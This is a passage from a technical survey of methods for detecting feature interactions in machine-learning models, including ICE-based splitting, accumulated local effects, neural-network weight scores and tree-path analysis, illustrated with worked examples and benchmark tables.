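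The cancellation is often partial. If the mean of x₃ were 0.1 instead of zero, the surface would show the interaction between x₁ and x₂ at a tenth of the strength it has in any single row. A low pairwise score can therefore mean that the interaction is weak everywhere or that it is strong but changes direction. Checking whether the ICE curves cross distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't identify the features responsible.

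### Splitting the data to find the partners

An early attempt to identify the partners grouped similar ICE curves and then described the groups. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, clustered curves with similar slopes and looked for a single rule, such as "temperature below 10 degrees", that picked out the rows in each cluster. However, a cluster of similar curves may have no simple description. When Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio tried the method on artificial data, two clusters matched the strongest partner well, but with five, some of the final groups still mixed curves of different shapes.

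Their own method, REPID, considers only groups that a simple rule can describe. It works like a decision tree whose target is a whole curve instead of a number:

1. Choose a feature of interest and compute its centred ICE curves on a grid.
2. Measure the variation as the squared distance between each curve and the average curve, summed over all rows and grid values.
3. Try every split point of every other feature. Each split divides the rows into two groups, and each group has its own average curve.
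4. Keep the split that leaves the least variation within the groups, then repeat within each group.

A partner's importance is the share of the original variation removed by splits on that feature. The shares of all the partners add up to an R², which measures how well the average curves represent the rows in their groups.

Herbinger and colleagues demonstrate REPID on 500 artificial rows in which the slope of x₂ changes by 16 depending on x₃ and by 8 depending on whether x₁ is positive. They trained a random forest and applied the method to x₂. REPID first split the data on x₃, which removed 83.5% of the variation. It then split both groups on x₁, which removed another 14%. Variation grows with the square of the change in slope, so the formula implies shares of 80% and 20%. The method therefore recovered the order and approximate size of the two interactions.

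Another experiment compared REPID with other scores on data with four features. The formula for the outcome contained all four main effects, the three pairwise products of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the product of all three. Each of the 30 repetitions fitted a linear model with the correct terms and checked whether x₁ or x₃ appeared to interact more strongly with x₂ according to each score.

| Change to the set-up | Order of the coefficients | H-statistic | Greenwell's score | REPID |
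|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Main effect of x₁ cut from 1 to 0.1 | Equal | x₁ higher | x₃ higher | Equal |
| All main effects cut to 0.1, x₁x₂ doubled | x₁ higher | Equal | x₁ higher | x₁ higher |
| x₁ and x₂ correlated at 0.9 | Equal | x₃ higher | Equal | Equal |

The two middle rows are strong evidence, because main effects should not affect a measure of interaction. The last row is more debatable. Herbinger and colleagues count a method as correct if it reproduces the order of the model's coefficients, but the size of an interaction also depends on the distribution of the inputs, so a score that changes with correlation is not necessarily wrong. They also computed the H-statistic from only 20 rows of data.

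In a harder test, x₂ interacted nonlinearly with five of nine other features. REPID found exactly those five. In an additive model with interaction terms, the H-statistic usually missed one. But Herbinger and colleagues restricted both models to the interactions in the formula. The test therefore shows that REPID can detect real interactions, but not how it handles the small accidental ones in an ordinary trained model.

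One real example is the effect of age in a random forest trained to predict survival on the Titanic. Sex accounted for 28% of the variation in the curves, passenger class for 17%, fare for 13% and port of embarkation for 6%. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival dropped sharply between birth and the age of 20 to 30. For women in the upper and middle classes or with expensive tickets, it was high at every age. The average curve shows only a decline up to the age of 20, so it describes neither group well.

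REPID's importances have the same weakness as the pairwise H². Each one is a percentage of the variation in a single feature's curves, so a feature that barely interacts can still have a partner with an importance of 80%. The total variation in the curves shows whether the feature interacts enough for these percentages to matter.

The tree can also miss partners that matter only in combination. In the model x₁x₂x₃, splitting on x₂ leaves both groups with half their curves rising and half falling, so it removes no variation. Only a second split, on x₃, would separate them. REPID chooses one split at a time, so nothing favors splitting on x₂ first. Even if it happened to do so, nearly all the interaction would be attributed to x₃.

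### Shared regions for several features

REPID builds a separate tree for each feature of interest, so someone who studies ten features gets ten sets of regions, which are hard to combine into one account of the model. GADGET instead builds a single tree for all of them. The user chooses which features to explain and which to split on, and each split minimises the variation summed over the features being explained. REPID is the special case of GADGET with one feature to explain and every other feature available for splitting.

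The tree can split on a feature that is also a feature of interest. If it splits on x₃, for example, the curves for x₃ cover a shorter range in each region. Each curve then has to be centered again using its mean over that range, because the old mean would leave differences in height that look like interaction.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a small neural network trained on 500 rows. The outcome rises with x₁ at a slope of 3 when x₃ is positive, and falls at the same rate otherwise. The average curve for x₁ is almost horizontal, so x₁ appears to have no influence, but the individual curves rise or fall steeply. Splitting at x₃ = 0 would give two regions with almost no interaction left, so a separate curve for each feature describes the model well within each region.

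With enough splits, GADGET provably reduces the remaining variation to zero, provided that the list of features for splitting includes every feature that interacts with those of interest. In practice, this would create too many regions to be useful. A shallow tree is easy to read but finds only the strongest interaction partners, and growing it deeper to find weaker ones produces dozens of plots. GADGET also includes a permutation test, which requires refitting the model, to check whether a feature's effect varies more than it would by chance.

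Regions suit interactions that switch at a threshold, such as working days versus days off, better than those where the effect changes gradually. For example, if the slope of x₁ equals x₃, every region contains a range of slopes, and each further split only narrows it. The regions also depend on curves that cover a feature's whole range, including values that a given row could never have, though GADGET can use local effects instead.

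### Second-order accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, avoid most of these unrealistic inputs. To measure a single feature's effect, the method divides the feature's range into intervals. For each row in an interval, it moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, keeps the rest of the row as it is, and records the change in the prediction. It averages these changes within each interval, then adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest. Since no row moves beyond its own interval, the method doesn't create inputs such as a newborn who is 180 cm tall.

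The second-order version does the same for a pair. It divides the range of x₁ at the points z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the range of x₂ at w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, which creates a grid of rectangular cells. For a row in the cell between zₖ₋₁ and zₖ and between wₘ₋₁ and wₘ, it computes how much the effect of x₁ changes as x₂ crosses the cell:

[f(zₖ, wₘ) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ)] − [f(zₖ, wₘ₋₁) − f(zₖ₋₁, wₘ₋₁)]

All the other features keep the row's own values. This second difference is zero for any additive function of x₁ and x₂. The remaining steps are:

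1. Average the second differences over the rows in each cell.
2. For each point on the grid, add up the averages of all the cells below and to the left of it.
3. Compute the ordinary ALE curve of this accumulated surface for each of the two features, and subtract both.
4. Subtract a constant so that the result has a mean of zero.

Step 3 is necessary because the sum starts from zero at one corner, which introduces artificial main effects. In the small table, the effect of x₂ is 20, 20 and 60 in the three rows, so the second differences are 0 and 40. The accumulated surface is 40 in the changed cell and 0 in the other five. If all six cells are equally common, removing the main effects leaves the same six numbers as with partial dependence. The two methods agree here because the features are independent and there are no other features to average over.

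Partial dependence and second-order accumulated local effects (ALE) can differ considerably when features are correlated. A partial dependence surface for height and age includes predictions for tall newborns, and a flexible model may return almost anything for them. Second-order ALE makes only small changes to the feature values in real rows. It also needs far fewer predictions. With 500 rows, it takes four predictions per row, or 2,000 for a pair of features, while the basic method for computing the pairwise H-statistic takes 750,000.

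The disadvantage is that each cell may contain few rows. With 20 intervals per feature, 1,000 rows are spread over 400 cells, an average of 2.5 per cell. If the features are strongly correlated, most of the rows lie in a narrow band and many cells are empty. An empty cell has no average, so the software must fill it in, for example by copying the nearest occupied cell. An error in one cell also affects every point above and to the right of it, because the surface is a running total. Wider cells contain more rows, but they blur the interaction and bring back some of the unrealistic combinations. Plotting the data points over the surface shows which parts of it are supported by data.

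Averaging within cells can also cancel interactions. For x₁x₂x₃, the second differences in x₁ and x₂ are proportional to x₃. If x₃ is independent of the other two features and has a mean of zero, these differences average to about zero in every cell, so second-order ALE misses the interaction, just as partial dependence does.

### Fitting smooth curves to local effects

Second-order ALE requires the user to choose a pair of features, and it produces a surface that many people find hard to read. In *SAILS* (June 2026), Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues start from one feature and look for all its interaction partners at once. They keep the first-order local effects of individual rows and model how these vary, instead of averaging them.

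In the model x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, the slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Among rows with nearly the same x₁, the first term is almost constant, so the slopes differ mainly because of x₂. SAILS divides the range of x₁ into intervals and computes each row's local slope from two predictions. In each interval, it fits a generalised additive model to these slopes, a sum of smooth curves with one for each of the other features. In this example, the curve for x₂ would be a line with slope 0.5. The main effect of x₂ isn't part of this curve because it doesn't affect the slope in x₁.

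SAILS decides which features interact with x₁ by testing, in each interval, whether a feature's curve is flat. It combines each feature's p-values across intervals using their harmonic mean, corrects for the number of features tested, and reports the features whose corrected p-value is below 0.05. Heiß and colleagues call this a heuristic because the usual test assumes random errors, while local slopes are computed from the model and contain no random noise.

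The curves also show the form of an interaction. If a feature's curve is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in x₁. If the curves differ only by a scaling factor, the interaction is a product of a function of x₁ and a function of the partner. SAILS measures how well one common curve fits all the intervals, first for the curves themselves and then for their ratios, and accepts a form when R² is at least 0.9. For any other interaction, it adds up the curves across the intervals to recover the full surface, which it draws as one line per interval.

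Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on a formula with nine features. In it, x₁ interacts with x₂ to x₆ through the terms x₁x₂, x₁ exp(x₃), x₁²x₄, x₁² log(|x₅| + 1) and sin(πx₁x₆), while x₇, x₈ and x₉ have no effect. They used 1,000 rows and 30 repetitions in each of four settings.

| Setting | Change | Finding the partners | Recognising the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None; features independent | Correct, with very few false positives | Perfect |
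| II | x₁ correlated with x₂ (0.3), x₃ (0.55), x₄ and x₇ (0.85) | Still reliable | Linear forms recognised; product forms often missed |
| III | x₁x₂x₃ added; features independent | Low error rates | Linear forms recognised; product forms missed |
| IV | cos(πx₁x₂x₄) and x₁²x₅x₆² added to III | Slightly weaker for x₅, slightly more false positives | Both measures get worse |

In setting II, SAILS correctly reported no interaction for x₇, which is strongly correlated with x₁ but has no effect. However, these results come from applying SAILS to the formula itself, which contains no accidental interactions. Heiß and colleagues also trained four kinds of model on the same data. For a support vector machine, SAILS often reported that x₁ interacted with every other feature, including the three irrelevant ones. This could be an error by SAILS or a correct description of the model, since nobody knows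 exactly which interactions the model had learned.

The additive models allow only for pairwise interactions with x₁. Heiß and colleagues suggest checking how well these models fit, because a poor fit would point to interactions among three or more features. In their simulations, however, this check would have missed the higher-order interactions present in two of the four settings, because the average R² rounded to 1.000 in all four. With 1,000 rows split into 19 intervals, each additive model had about 53 rows and seven basis functions for each of eight features. It therefore had roughly as many coefficients as rows and could fit almost any data. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge that a score computed on the rows used for fitting can't detect overfitting. Holding back some rows from each interval would make the check more informative.

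A pure three-way interaction would be a particular problem. For the function x₁x₂x₃ alone, the local slope in x₁ is x₂x₃. If the features are independent and average zero, no sum of separate curves for x₂ and x₃ can capture any of that slope. The settings do not test this case, because x₂ and x₃ each also interact with x₁ in a pair.

Heiß and colleagues predicted hourly electricity use in one zone of Tetouan, a city in Morocco, from a year of weather and calendar data. Their boosted-tree model reached an R² of 0.92 on the last two months, which were held out from training. They applied SAILS to total solar radiation, and all six other features passed the test for interaction with it. The p-values ranged from around 10⁻²⁵⁰ to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such small values are expected with thousands of rows and no random noise, because even a negligible interaction is then easy to distinguish from zero.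 The test is therefore little help in choosing between interaction partners in a large data set, which requires a measure of interaction strength.

The curves are more informative. Moderate radiation goes with higher predicted use in the evening, and low radiation with higher use during the day, which Heiß and colleagues attribute to lighting at dusk and under cloud. Predicted use also rises when radiation and temperature are both low or both high, which fits demand for heating and cooling. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the plots, and a different pattern might have seemed just as reasonable. None of the interactions met the 0.9 threshold for a linear or product form, though wind speed came close to a product, at 0.889.

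Heiß and colleagues acknowledge several limits of SAILS. It handles only regression so far, correlation between features makes it less reliable at identifying an interaction's form, and they have not proved that the fitted curves converge to the true interactions. They compare SAILS with known formulas but not with other detectors, so it is unclear whether it finds interacting features more reliably than REPID or the total H-statistic.

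## Reading interactions from the weights of a neural network

The H-statistic, ICE curves and accumulated local effects all need the model's predictions on altered inputs. Tsang and colleagues' Neural Interaction Detection (NID) instead scores every pair of features directly from a trained network's weights, using only a few matrix operations. It can also propose interactions among three or more features without testing every combination.

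### Where features can meet

The output of a feedforward network is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer, and addition creates no interactions. Two features can therefore interact only if both feed into the same hidden unit, directly or through earlier units. If no hidden unit depends on both x₁ and x₂, then each last-layer unit leaves out at least one of them. The output is then the sum of a part that doesn't depend on x₁ and a part that doesn't depend on x₂, so by definition the two features don't interact. The same argument works for larger sets of features.

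Almost every pair of features in a trained network meets this condition, so NID measures how strongly the features connect to a shared unit and how strongly that unit connects to the output.

### The score

NID looks for interactions only at the first hidden layer. The influence of each first-layer unit on the output is an entry of the vector

z = |w| · |W_L| · … · |W₂|

where W₂ to W_L hold the weights between successive hidden layers, w holds the output weights, and the bars mean that every weight enters with its absolute value. This is the same as following every path from the unit to the output, multiplying the absolute weights along each path, and adding the results. For example, suppose a unit feeds two second-layer units with weights 1 and 0.5, and their output weights are 1 and −2. Its influence is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

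The score of a pair is the sum, over all first-layer units s, of the unit's influence times the smaller of the two incoming weights:

ω(i, j) = Σ zₛ · min(|wₛᵢ|, |wₛⱼ|)

Consider a network with three features and two first-layer units:

| | Weight from x₁ | Weight from x₂ | Weight from x₃ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Unit B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The weights are absolute values. The pair x₁ and x₂ scores 2.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.65. The pair x₂ and x₃ scores 2.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and the pair x₁ and x₃ scores 2.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

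Tsang and colleagues chose the minimum partly by reasoning and partly by experiment. If one feature has zero weight, the unit creates no interaction, so the score should be zero. This rules out the arithmetic mean and the maximum but leaves the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum. They compared six kinds of average on ten test functions, counting how many correct interactions ranked above the first false one, and the minimum did best.

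"Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights" also analyses a single ReLU unit with two inputs between −1 and 1. It approximates the unit's output with a quadratic function and takes the coefficient of x₁x₂ as the interaction's strength. This coefficient is between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the larger one barely changes the coefficient, while doubling the smaller one almost doubles it.

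The score depends on the units of the inputs. If a distance is given in metres instead of kilometres, its weights must be a thousand times smaller for the network to make the same predictions, and the scores of pairs that include distance shrink. Features should therefore be on a common scale before training.

### Proposing larger sets

Thirty features form more than a billion sets of two or more, too many to score one by one. For each first-layer unit, NID sorts the incoming weights by absolute size and scores only the top two features, the top three, and so on. Because the score uses the smallest absolute weight in the set, no other set of the same size can score higher at that unit. This leaves at most 29 sets per unit, or 4,060 for a network with 140 first-layer units, the number in most of Tsang and colleagues' experiments.

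A set's total score is the sum of its scores at the units where it is a candidate. In the example, the candidates at unit A are {1, 2}, which scores 1.6, and {1, 2, 3}, which scores 0.2. At unit B they are {2, 3}, which scores 0.3, and {1, 2, 3}, which scores 0.05. The ranking is therefore {1, 2} at 1.6, {2, 3} at 0.3 and {1, 2, 3} at 0.25, while {1, 3} is not a candidate at any unit. A larger set never scores higher than the best pair at a single unit, but it may be a candidate at more units, so its total can exceed those of some pairs it contains. NID can then drop those pairs as redundant, because the larger interaction implies them.

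### Training the network and choosing a cutoff

The formula works on the weights of any suitable network, but Tsang and colleagues train theirs with L1 regularisation to aid detection. This adds to the training error a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so connections that do little to improve the fit shrink towards zero. Without a penalty like this, many weak paths could add up to a large score for features that barely interact.

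A plain network has to represent main effects with the same hidden units that create interactions, so a feature with a strong main effect can have large weights there even if it interacts with nothing. Tsang and colleagues therefore also train a variant called MLP-M, which adds a separate small network for each feature and sums all the outputs. The L1 penalty applies only to the main network. This encourages training to represent main effects in the small networks, whose weights don't count towards the score.

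To choose how many of the ranked interactions to report, they build another model from small networks, one for each feature and one for each of the top K interactions. They increase K until this model predicts held-out rows as well as MLP-M does. The resulting list is sufficient for prediction, but this rule doesn't limit the share of false interactions on it.

### Results on ten artificial functions

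The standard set of ten test functions, F₁ to F₁₀, comes from this paper, though F₁ itself is older. Each function has ten features and mixes interactions of different sizes, strengths and shapes, many of which share features. F₈, for example, is

x₁x₂ + 2^(x₃+x₅+x₆) + 2^(x₃+x₄+x₅+x₇) + sin(x₇ sin(x₈+x₉)) + arccos(0.9x₁₀)

Tsang and colleagues generated 30,000 rows from each function and used a third of them for training. They drew all features uniformly between −1 and 1, except in F₁. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that doesn't interact. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5. When more than two features interacted, they counted every pair among those features as interacting.

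The table shows the AUC of NID on a plain network and on MLP-M, alongside two of the four comparison methods, the H-statistic and Additive Groves. The H-statistic is computed on RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's rule-based model. Additive Groves trains one tree ensemble freely and another without the interaction being tested, then compares their accuracy.

| Function | Interacting sets | RuleFit | Additive Groves | NID, plain | NID, MLP-M |
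|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | {1,2,3}, {3,5}, {2,7}, {7,8,9,10} | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| F₂ | Same as F₁ | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F₃ | {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,5,7,8} | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| F₄ | Same as F₃, plus {1,4} | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.996 |
| F₅ | {1,2,3}, {4,5}, {6,7}, {8,9,10} | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F₆ | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6,8}, {8,9,10} | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
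| F₇ | {1,2}, {3,4,6}, {7,9}, {4,5,6,7,8} | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| F₈ | {1,2}, {3,5,6}, {7,8,9}, {3,4,5,7} | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F₉ | {5,6}, {9,10}, {6,7,8}, {1,2,3,4,5} | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F₁₀ | {1,2}, {4,5}, {7,9}, {3,5,7} | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Two methods based on quadratic models, two-way analysis of variance and the hierarchical lasso, did worse, averaging 0.72 and 0.70. Both did well on F₁ but scored close to chance on some of the other functions, probably because products and squares can't approximate many of their shapes.

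About three quarters of the average lead of NID on MLP-M over Additive Groves comes from one function, F₅, and Additive Groves scored slightly higher on four others. However, Additive Groves has to train new models for each test, and NID ran orders of magnitude faster. The comparison with RuleFit is harder to interpret because RuleFit uses a different model as well as a different detector. Its low scores could come from its statistic or from a rule ensemble that learned the function less well.

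The separate networks for main effects helped on F₂ and F₄ but hurt badly on F₆. The interaction of x₈, x₉ and x₁₀ in F₆ is √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²). When one of the three features is near −1 or 1, this is close to a constant plus half the square of each of the others. Plots of the three small networks showed these parabolas, so the small networks had learned much of an interaction that the main network should have learned. A network without these separate parts avoids this problem, but its scores may include main effects. It would be sensible to run both versions and examine the pairs on which they differ.

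The type of penalty made little difference. With 100,000 rows, six versions, including L1, L2 (which penalises squared weights) and several that penalise weights in groups, had average AUCs between 0.93 and 0.95. NID also worked well with many features. Its AUC was 0.984 with 1,000 features, 10,000 rows and 950 true pairs.

NID did much worse at identifying exact sets. In a test with 200 features and products of two to five features, 90% of the pairs it reported were correct, but it found only 21% of the true ones. Shooter, a method that assumes interactions are products, found all of them. The sets that NID proposes tend to be nested, whereas many of the products in this test were not. NID also tends to report x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ as one three-way interaction, although the expression contains only pairwise ones. Tsang and colleagues couldn't tell whether their ranking caused this error or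 the network had learned a three-way interaction as an approximation.

### Results on real data

Nobody knows the true interactions in real data, so Tsang and colleagues measured whether the detected ones were enough to predict well. They compared the performance of an additive model and MLP-M on test rows, then calculated how much of the gap the detected interactions closed.

| Task | Features | Interactions kept (median) | Average size | Share of gap closed |
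|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 99% |
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 12 | 12 | 4.7 | 99% |
| Detecting Higgs boson decays | 30 | 11 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Telling letters A–M from N–Z | 16 | 1 | 16 | 101% |

The housing result is convincing. Two of the 28 possible pairs were enough to match the full network, and the top pair was longitude and latitude, which together specify a location. The letter result barely tests detection, since the only interaction NID reported contains all 16 features, and a network with access to every feature will perform about as well as MLP-M. The bicycle and Higgs results fall in between, because their sets are large enough to predict well even if some of the features in them don't belong.

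### When the score and the interaction disagree

A shared unit is necessary for an interaction but not sufficient. Tsang and colleagues give a counterexample with two ReLU units:

max(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, 0) − max(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂, 0) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Each unit alone creates an interaction, but the two cancel and leave a purely additive function. NID ignores signs, so it adds the two scores instead of subtracting them. Tsang and colleagues consider exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained network. But partial cancellation also inflates the score, and a plain ReLU network can easily produce it when it has to represent a linear main effect.

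The influence zₛ has a similar weakness, because it is an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the unit, and the actual rate can be much smaller. The unit with influence 2 in the earlier example reaches the output along two paths, one with weight product 1 × 1 and the other with 0.5 × (−2). When both second-layer units are active, the paths cancel and the first-layer unit has no effect on the output.

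NID also ignores biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. Suppose unit A has a bias of 2 and all inputs lie between −1 and 1. The absolute values of its incoming weights sum to 1.8, so its weighted sum plus bias is always positive and the ReLU passes it through unchanged. The unit behaves linearly and creates no interaction itself, but it still adds 1.6 to the score of x₁ and x₂. With a bias of −2, it would always output zero but still add 1.6 to the score.

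The score can also miss interactions because it looks only at the first layer. Suppose one first-layer unit passes on x₁, another passes on x₂, and a second-layer unit computes max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this is logical AND, so the features interact. But no first-layer unit receives both features, so every minimum is zero and so is the score. Tsang and colleagues justify the restriction by speed and by their test results, and leave later layers to future work.

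NID is still useful for ranking despite these errors, since its average AUC of 0.92 comes from trained networks in which all of them could occur. But they do mean that a score of 1.65 has no interpretation in the units of the prediction, unlike the square root of the interaction energy. The score also doesn't show where in the data the interaction occurs or its direction. Computing the joint-effect surfaces of the top pairs would supply this information and expose many false findings.

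### Which networks it covers

NID works on fully connected feedforward networks, in which every unit receives all the values from the layer before. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019) point out in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* that it can't handle convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. NID also doesn't apply to tree ensembles, which have no such weights. For a classifier, the score usually describes interactions in log-odds, because the conversion to a probability comes after the last weights. Someone without access to the weights could train a new network on the same data, but the results would describe the new network.

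### Following connections through every layer

*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the score with one that takes all layers into account. Its method, Persistence Interaction Detection, divides every weight by the largest one, removes all the connections, and restores them from strongest to weakest. A set of features becomes a candidate once the restored connections link all its members to the output, and stops being one when another feature joins the set. The strength of the interaction is the difference between the weights at which the set starts and stops being a candidate.

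If the largest weight in unit A's network is 1 and every weight on the path from unit A to the output is above 0.9, the set {1, 2} appears at 0.8 and disappears at 0.1, when x₃ joins. Its strength there is therefore 0.7. If the weight from x₃ were 0.75, the strength would be only 0.05, although NID's score for the pair would stay the same. The method thus favours sets whose weights are much larger than those of other features. Liu and colleagues prove that small changes to the weights don't greatly alter the results, and report better detection than earlier methods. But their measure uses only the sizes of the weights, so cancellation between positive and negative paths remains a problem.

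### Replacing weights with derivatives

Cui and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a network that predicts better doesn't necessarily give better NID scores. Tsang and colleagues agree in a survey, noting that NID merely assumes this link. NID also doesn't measure how uncertain its scores are.

Cui and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and measure interactions by the mixed second derivative of the output. The derivative varies across the data, so its values have to be combined. Averaging them directly lets positive and negative interactions cancel, while averaging their absolute values avoids this but accumulates noise. Their compromise, the Group Expected Hessian, groups similar rows, averages the derivative within each group, and then averages the absolute values of the results. Repeating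 the calculation with different draws of the weights gives a 95% interval for each pair, and a pair counts as significant if its interval excludes zero. They prove that the error in these scores has an upper bound that shrinks with the network's prediction error. Like other measures based on mixed derivatives, the method doesn't work on ReLU networks.

To count false findings, they shuffled the outcomes in three real data sets, which removed every true interaction, and retrained the network 500 times on each. About 5% of pairs should then be significant.

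| Data | Direct average | Grouped average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bicycle rentals | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21% |
| Energy efficiency | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

The grouped version's rate was close to 5% on two data sets but almost twice that on the housing data. On the original housing data, it ranked the interaction between total rooms and population first, with a score of 1.53 and an interval from 0.03 to 3.03. Longitude and latitude came second, with a score of 0.90 and an interval from 0.24 to 1.56. The intervals show that the second finding is more secure than the first, despite its lower rank.

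In a simulation with eight features and seven true pairs, the grouped version found the true pairs in noisier data than NID did. Both methods used the same trained network, so the difference can't be due to one having a better network. But the network was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Tsang and colleagues had not used dropout in their own experiments because it made MLP-M predict much worse.

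### Making features compete with artificial copies

*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) adapts the weight-based approach to limit the false discovery rate. The network receives each feature along with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same dependence on the other features but no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide. In the first layer, called the pairwise-coupling layer, each unit receives only one feature and its knockoff, with equal initial weights. If the real feature has a much larger weight than its knockoff after training, this is evidence that the feature matters.

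Their pair score multiplies the two features' weights at each first-layer unit instead of taking the minimum, and it keeps the signs. In Tsang and colleagues' counterexample, the two units' contributions then cancel, and the score is correctly zero. However, the contributions also cancel for max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), so the score is zero even though x₁ and x₂ interact.

Chen and colleagues tested this score on F₁ to F₁₀ with 20 irrelevant features added, aiming for a false discovery rate of at most 20%. Both this score and one based on derivatives found nearly all the true pairs but exceeded the target rate. They argue that this happens because two individually important features tend to score higher than a random pair even if they don't interact. They then divided each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two features' individual importances, which brought the false discovery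 rate well below 20%. The ranking was about as accurate as before, except for the weight-based score on F₇. Main effects therefore had little effect on the ranking, but they made it hard to choose a cutoff between real and false interactions.

Diamond, a later method by Chen and colleagues for discovering interactions with error control, keeps the coupling layer for neural networks and includes the weight-based score as one option. It removes the individual importances by regression instead of division.

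Both papers draw the inputs of F₁ to F₁₀ from 0 to 1 rather than from −1 to 1, which changes some of the interactions. For example, F₇ contains the term max(x₃x₄ + x₆, 0). For positive inputs this equals x₃x₄ + x₆, so x₃ and x₆ no longer interact. Scores on these ten functions are therefore comparable between papers only if the input ranges match.

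## Finding interactions in random forests and boosted trees

Tree ensembles have no weights for NID to score, but their splits also contain information about interactions. A decision tree sends each row along a path of splits from the root to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The features on that path together determine which rows reach the leaf, so several detectors look for features that share a path, much as NID looks for features that share a hidden unit.

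### What a shared path implies

A tree's prediction is the sum, over its leaves, of each leaf's value times an indicator that is 1 for rows that reach the leaf and 0 for other rows. The indicator depends only on the features used in splits along the path to that leaf. If no path in any tree contains both x₁ and x₂, no term depends on both, so the two features don't interact. This holds on the scale on which the trees' outputs are added or averaged, usually log-odds for a boosted classifier and probabilities for a random forest.

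Tree size therefore limits which interactions a model can contain. Friedman and Popescu note that trees with two leaves produce only main effects, and that a tree with L leaves can have at most L − 1 features on a path. The R package *pre*, which Fokkema (2017) describes in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, grows trees to a depth of three by default, so its models can't contain an interaction among four features. In a forest of several hundred deep trees, however, most pairs of features share a path in at least one tree, so checking for shared paths rules out very few interactions.

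Two features on the same path don't necessarily interact, and an interaction in a tree may not exist in the data. Gao and Sun give an example with two features that take the values −1 and 1, where the true function is a·x₁ + b·x₂. If a is larger than b, the tree splits on x₁ first. A tree limited to three leaves can then split on x₂ in only one branch, here the one where x₁ = 1, so x₂ affects its predictions only in that branch.

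| x₁ | x₂ | Truth | Three-leaf tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −a − b | −a |
| −1 | 1 | −a + b | −a |
| 1 | −1 | a − b | a − b |
| 1 | 1 | a + b | a + b |

Raising x₂ from −1 to 1 adds nothing in the first branch and 2b in the second. The tree's formula is therefore a·x₁ + (b/2)x₂ + (b/2)x₁x₂, which has only half the true main effect of x₂ and a false interaction of the same size. More data doesn't help, because the error comes from the limit on leaves, not from noise. Gao and Sun point out that a tree of this shape fits the same false pattern on every sample. This requires the tree to split the same branch each time. If both branches have the same number of rows, which one gets split depends on noise. But if 60% of the rows have x₁ = 1, splitting that branch removes more error, so with large samples the tree will almost always split it.

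With a fourth leaf, the tree could split on x₂ in both branches and reproduce the true function exactly. Both features would then be on all four paths, but they would not interact. Counting shared paths would therefore rank the four-leaf tree above the three-leaf tree, even though only the three-leaf tree has an interaction.

False interactions can also cancel between trees. A three-leaf tree that splits on x₂ where x₁ = −1 contains −(b/2)x₁x₂, so the average of the two trees is additive. Boosting, which fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, removes the false interaction gradually. Every further three-leaf tree halves it if there is no noise, the four combinations are equally common, and each tree is added at full strength. Friedman and Popescu conclude that finding the actual interactions requires analysing the whole prediction function rather than its individual rules. Fokkema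 adds that a rule with several features may reflect only the main effects of correlated features.

### Discouraging spurious interactions while trees grow

Correlated features can also produce false interactions in trees. Suppose the outcome follows a curve in x₁, and x₃ is nearly a copy of x₁. A tree can fit the curve by splitting repeatedly on x₁, but it can do almost as well by splitting once on x₁ and then on x₃. A tree that splits on both features may contain an interaction between them that the true function does not have.

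Normally, the algorithm splits on the feature with the largest estimated improvement Zⱼ. Friedman and Popescu first multiply Zⱼ by a number κ greater than 1 if the path to the current node already contains a split on feature j. For example, suppose another split on x₁ would improve the fit by 10 and a split on x₃ by 11. The ordinary rule chooses x₃, but κ = 1.2 raises the value for x₁ to 12, so the next split is on x₁. Correlated features can still appear in separate trees or branches, where they don't create interactions with each other.

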